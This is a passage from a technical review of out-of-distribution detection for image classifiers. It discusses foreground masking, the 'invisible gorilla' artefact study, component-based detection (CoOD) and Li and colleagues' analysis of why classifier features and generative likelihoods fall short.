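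This error is easy to miss because the program still returns a plausible mask and an ordinary score. A developer can expose it by scoring the same image with masks from two different segmenters, and again with the masks enlarged by a few pixels. If a deer scores 5.2 with one mask and 3.1 with another, and the threshold is 4, the result depends on the mask. The system can then pass the image to a person. Some familiar images will show the same disagreement, so the developer has to count these as false alarms when choosing the threshold.

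Keeping the original image alongside the masked views is not enough protection, as CASOD's poor results with a different segmenter showed.

A more promising remedy is to use the location only to match objects, as SAM3-O2D2 does, and not to select the pixels that the network scores. Görnhardt and colleagues added random errors to the corners of the object detector's boxes. At the highest of three noise levels, the AUROC of their method stayed at 97.5%. RONIN's AUROC fell from 90.7% to 88.4%, and its FPR95 rose from 27.8% to 34.6%. But they added the same kind of errors to the boxes of familiar and unfamiliar objects. A test with larger errors on the unfamiliar objects would be closer to what happens with a deer.

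### Class information outside the foreground

Even a perfect mask removes useful information if the class depends on the surroundings. Suppose a farmer wants to distinguish grazing cows from cows kept in a barn. The animals look the same, so the background determines the class. An ImageNet class such as "seashore" may have no main object to outline. A small animal in the distance may be recognisable only from its setting.

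The opposite problem occurs when the foreground contains misleading information, as with the bald men in CelebA. The foreground is therefore not always what determines the label, because the relevant features depend as much on the list of classes as on the image.

When the assumption fails for particular classes, their accuracy drops if the background is blank. If accuracy falls for "seashore" but not for "cow", the masks are probably fine and the assumption fails only for "seashore". If it falls for nearly every class, the masks or the fill colour are more likely to be the cause. A sensible remedy is to keep the whole-image score for the classes that need it and choose a separate threshold using familiar images of those classes. If features within the object are misleading, the developer needs training images in which those features vary independently of the label.

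### Unfamiliar things outside the object

A method that concentrates on the main object tends to miss anomalies elsewhere in the image. Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, found that detectors built on ordinary classifiers, which have no explicit mask, are better at finding a small foreign object, or artefact, when it looks like the part of the image that the classifier relies on. The name comes from a psychology experiment in which people counting passes between basketball players in white shirts often failed to see a person in a black gorilla suit walk through the scene.

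In their main test, Anthony and colleagues trained classifiers to tell malignant from benign skin lesions in photographs without rulers, ink or colour charts, then checked whether detectors could flag photographs that contained ink or a chart. They labelled the artefacts by colour in 11,355 images across three public datasets. Lesions are reddish brown on average, so red ink counts as similar to the region of interest, while green, purple and black ink count as dissimilar. With Mahalanobis distance, AUROC was 31.5% higher for red ink than for black.

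That is odd if one expects images that look less like the training set to be easier to flag. But red and black artefacts might also differ in size or position, so the researchers recoloured the charts. They turned red, orange and yellow charts black, and gave green, blue, black and grey charts the average colour of a lesion. If something other than colour had made the red charts easy to detect, they should have stayed easy to detect after turning black. Instead, nearly all the methods were now better at detecting the lesion-coloured charts.

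A second experiment changed the region of interest and kept the artefact the same. The classifiers were trained to detect enlarged hearts, which appear bright in chest X-rays, and the artefact was a square covering 1% of the image. Mahalanobis distance detected the brightest squares better than the darkest, by an average of 6.31% in AUROC. When Anthony and colleagues darkened the heart in every training image and retrained the classifiers, the method detected the dark squares better, by 4.28%. This is strong evidence that the effect depends on which image features the classifier has learned to use.

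The researchers tested 40 detection methods, with 25 training runs each. On the real skin photographs, methods based on features scored an average of 7.1 AUROC points lower on dissimilar artefacts than on similar ones, and methods based on the classifier's output scored an average of 1.5 points lower. Tests on industrial pictures of pills and metal nuts gave similar results, but they included only 18 and 16 unfamiliar images, respectively.

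The proposed explanation is that Mahalanobis distance gives little weight to directions in which the training images vary a lot, and lesions vary a lot in colour. The researchers found that the features that respond most to an artefact's colour also tend to vary most among training images, with a rank correlation of 0.47. Black ink may therefore move an image a long way in feature space without changing its score much.

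As with the cow on the beach, the lesion still belongs to a known class, so whether a detector should flag these pictures depends on the user. Here there is good reason to flag them, because purple ink lowered the classifier's accuracy by 20 percentage points and black ink by 9.

An explicit mask would probably make the problem worse. If a program outlines the lesion and discards the skin around it, it also discards the ink beside the lesion, so the ink cannot affect the score, whatever its colour. A developer can check for this by pasting the same small patch into familiar images in several colours, inside and outside the mask, and comparing how often the detector flags each version.

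One remedy, randomly changing the colours of the training images, helped some methods and hurt others, and strong changes also lowered accuracy by 5.5 points. Removing the five feature directions most sensitive to artefact colour worked better. Anthony and colleagues used the colour charts to find those directions, and removing them reduced the gap between red and other inks for several feature-based methods. However, this requires examples of artefacts in different colours, which a developer may not have. A simpler addition to a separation method is a second detector that compares only the background with familiar backgrounds. It would flag both strange ink on the skin and the cow on the beach.

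The study left out CLIP and similar models because their training data probably included these public images. It therefore doesn't show whether LoCoOp or Mambo would have the same weakness.

### Familiar parts in an unfamiliar arrangement

Sometimes every part of an image is familiar, but the parts are arranged differently. A cup and a basket both have a body and a handle, but the handle is in a different place. Comparing patches one at a time cannot reveal this difference, because each patch may match something in the training set.

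*Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Liu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) divides the foreground further, into the parts of the object. The method, CoOD, uses a language model to list the visible parts of every known class. It then locates the object and each part with maps similar to class activation maps. For each part, it blurs everything else in the image and uses CLIP to compare the result with the part's name.

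CoOD computes two values for each class and takes the highest of each. The first is the probability of the class multiplied by the average probability of its parts. Suppose a cow photograph has a cow probability of 0.9 and part probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 for head, legs and hide. The average is 0.8, so the value is 0.72. If CLIP also assigns a deer photograph a cow probability of 0.9, the probability for the head might be only 0.3. With the same probabilities for legs and hide, the average falls to 0.6 and the value to 0.54.

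The second value concerns the arrangement. For each part, the program picks the patches that best represent it and pairs them with patches in a small set of familiar images. It then shifts, stretches or rotates the layout to fit the familiar one as closely as possible. If $s_m$ is the similarity of pair $m$, $d_m$ is the distance that remains between its two positions, and there are $M$ pairs, the value is

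$$\mathrm{CCS}(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} e^{-d_m^2}\, s_m$$

Four pairs with a similarity of 0.8 and no remaining distance give a value of 0.8. If one patch is 2 units from where it should be, its contribution falls almost to zero and the value drops to 0.60. In the convention used here, the OOD score is the negative of the sum of the two values, with a weight on the second.

The table gives FPR95 in per cent. CoOD-F is a faster version that compares the part names with the whole image, without locating any parts or checking their arrangement.

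| Unfamiliar images | MCM | CoOD-F | CoOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four usual sets for ImageNet | 37.6 | 17.9 | 18.6 |
| Other bird species | 73.0 | 31.7 | 22.7 |
| ImageNet classes with similar parts, arranged differently | 78.0 | 83.4 | 66.7 |
| Generated objects with misplaced parts | 95.5 | 58.0 | 46.4 |

The bird result is the most relevant to telling a deer from a cow. Most of its 50-point improvement comes from the list of parts, since CoOD-F accounts for 41 of those points. On the usual ImageNet sets, locating the parts made FPR95 slightly worse. The method can also work without part names. When Liu and colleagues replaced them with clusters of similar image regions, FPR95 on the birds rose by 9.5 points but was still far better than MCM's. In a separate test on birds with existing part labels, using a single part, such as the head, lowered FPR95 from 73.0% to 18.7%. Four parts gave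 15.8%, but twelve gave 21.3%, probably because CLIP cannot represent very small parts well.

Checking the arrangement seems to help on the last two rows, though the evidence is weaker than it looks. CoOD still accepts two thirds of the rearranged ImageNet classes. The researchers made the generated pictures by prompting an image generator to put a part in an impossible position. CoOD-F doesn't check positions, but it reached an AUROC of 81.1% on these pictures, against 54.5% for MCM. ViM, which uses neither parts nor positions, reached 76.3%. Something other than the arrangement, such as the generator's style, may therefore distinguish these pictures. The test lacks a control set of ordinary objects from the same generator, which the detector should accept.

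CoOD assumes that each class has nameable parts in a fairly stable layout, instead of assuming one foreground. A cow lying down with its legs folded violates this assumption unless the familiar images used for comparison include a similar pose. This failure would show up as false alarms on known animals in unusual positions. One remedy is a larger comparison set, although making it ten times larger raised AUROC by only 0.2 points in the paper's test. For classes without clear parts, the language model lists few or none, and CoOD behaves much like a whole-image detector. CoOD is also slow, processing 1.5 images per second compared with 89 for MCM.

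### Can classifier features settle the matter?

Li and colleagues argue that giving the detector a better view of the image, as every remedy so far tries to do, doesn't address the real problem with detectors built on ordinary classifiers. A classifier trained to tell cats from dogs learns the features that distinguish them, but its training doesn't require it to learn what separates both from everything else. If an aeroplane happens to have some of those features, the classifier may confidently call it a cat, although it looks nothing like one.

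One of their small experiments shows this. They trained a ResNet-18 on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on images of dogs. The features of dogs and cats overlapped almost entirely, and Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the training classes with an AUROC of only 53.7%. Outlining the dog perfectly would not have helped much, because training had not required the network to represent the difference between dogs and cats.

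They divide the errors of Mahalanobis distance into two main kinds. To measure the first, they train a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, which no real detector could do. They attribute any remaining error to features that don't distinguish the two groups. The second kind comes from irrelevant features that obscure the useful ones. Using the unfamiliar images to choose the most useful feature directions raised AUROC by more than 10 points on average. But directions chosen for ImageNet-OOD worsened detection of textures and iNaturalist images, so choosing them requires knowing what kind of unfamiliar images to expect.

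Li and colleagues' term for the first kind of error, "irreducible", is slightly too strong, since a non-linear classifier might separate features that a linear one cannot. The error also shrinks slowly as models get larger, but on ImageNet-OOD it was still above 5% for the largest model they tested, which was trained on images from across the internet.

They also consider several solutions. One is to measure the uncertainty in the model's weights, for example by training several networks and comparing them. This uncertainty shrinks as the familiar training set grows, even though unfamiliar images remain just as unfamiliar. Another is to add a class for "anything else". They trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. It identified bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

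This second experiment bears directly on methods that train on backgrounds. An extra output that has learned to reject grass should recognise other scenes, as the results for Pei's method suggest, but it may fail to reject a deer, which is closer to a cow than to grass. Training with outliers can also harm the classifier itself. In one of their tests, outlier exposure lowered its accuracy by more than 10% on known objects with a changed appearance. KIRBY avoids this by leaving the classifier frozen.

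A generative model does not solve the problem either, because it estimates how probable an image is among familiar ones, $p(x)$. By Bayes' rule, the ranking that detection needs is

$$\frac{p(x \mid \text{OOD})}{p(x)}$$

and the numerator depends on the unfamiliar images. Li and colleagues illustrate the difference with familiar data from a normal distribution around 0 and unfamiliar data from one around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar data treats values far from 0 in either direction as unfamiliar, which gives an AUROC of 85.5%. A badly wrong model, centred far to the left, treats larger values as more unfamiliar and gets 92.1%. Had the unfamiliar data been around −2 instead, the same wrong model would have scored 7.9%. It is better only if one already knows on which side the unfamiliar data lie, the kind of knowledge that the 2021 proof says a detector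 must assume.

Separating foreground from background does not by itself resolve this problem, because a score for a cut-out deer still measures uncertainty or distance. The likelihood ratio of Ren and colleagues has the form that Bayes' rule calls for, but it uses noisy copies of the training images in place of unfamiliar ones. Methods that use backgrounds as stand-ins do something similar. Both approaches come closer to measuring whether an image is unfamiliar, but they depend on a guess about which unfamiliar images will arrive.

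Even granting all this, the best argument for separation is that it can reduce the second kind of error. If the developer knows that only the animals will change, as with a fixed camera over a meadow, features of the grass are irrelevant, and the developer can remove them without having seen a deer. This knowledge about the camera partly replaces the examples of unfamiliar images that Li and colleagues needed. It is also easy to check, unlike a claim that a detector works on unfamiliar images in general. However, the cow's pose and the lighting also add irrelevant features, and for a user who expects bare textures, the background may be the most useful part.

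The reply also doesn't cover the first kind of error. If the network has never learned the difference between a deer and a cow, that information has to come from elsewhere. SAM3-O2D2 gets it from a model trained on a much wider range of objects, which can reject the label "cow" because it has learned what sets cows apart from many other animals. Li and colleagues agree that broad pretraining helps but maintain that it doesn't remove the mismatch.

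To test how far the reply holds, researchers could divide the errors again, once on whole images and once on images with hand-drawn masks. They would use the same classifier, retrained briefly on masked images so that the blank areas don't cause errors of their own. If separation works as its defenders hope, the error from irrelevant features should fall while the error from indistinguishable features stays about the same. If the second error rises, the masks are removing information that the detector needs.
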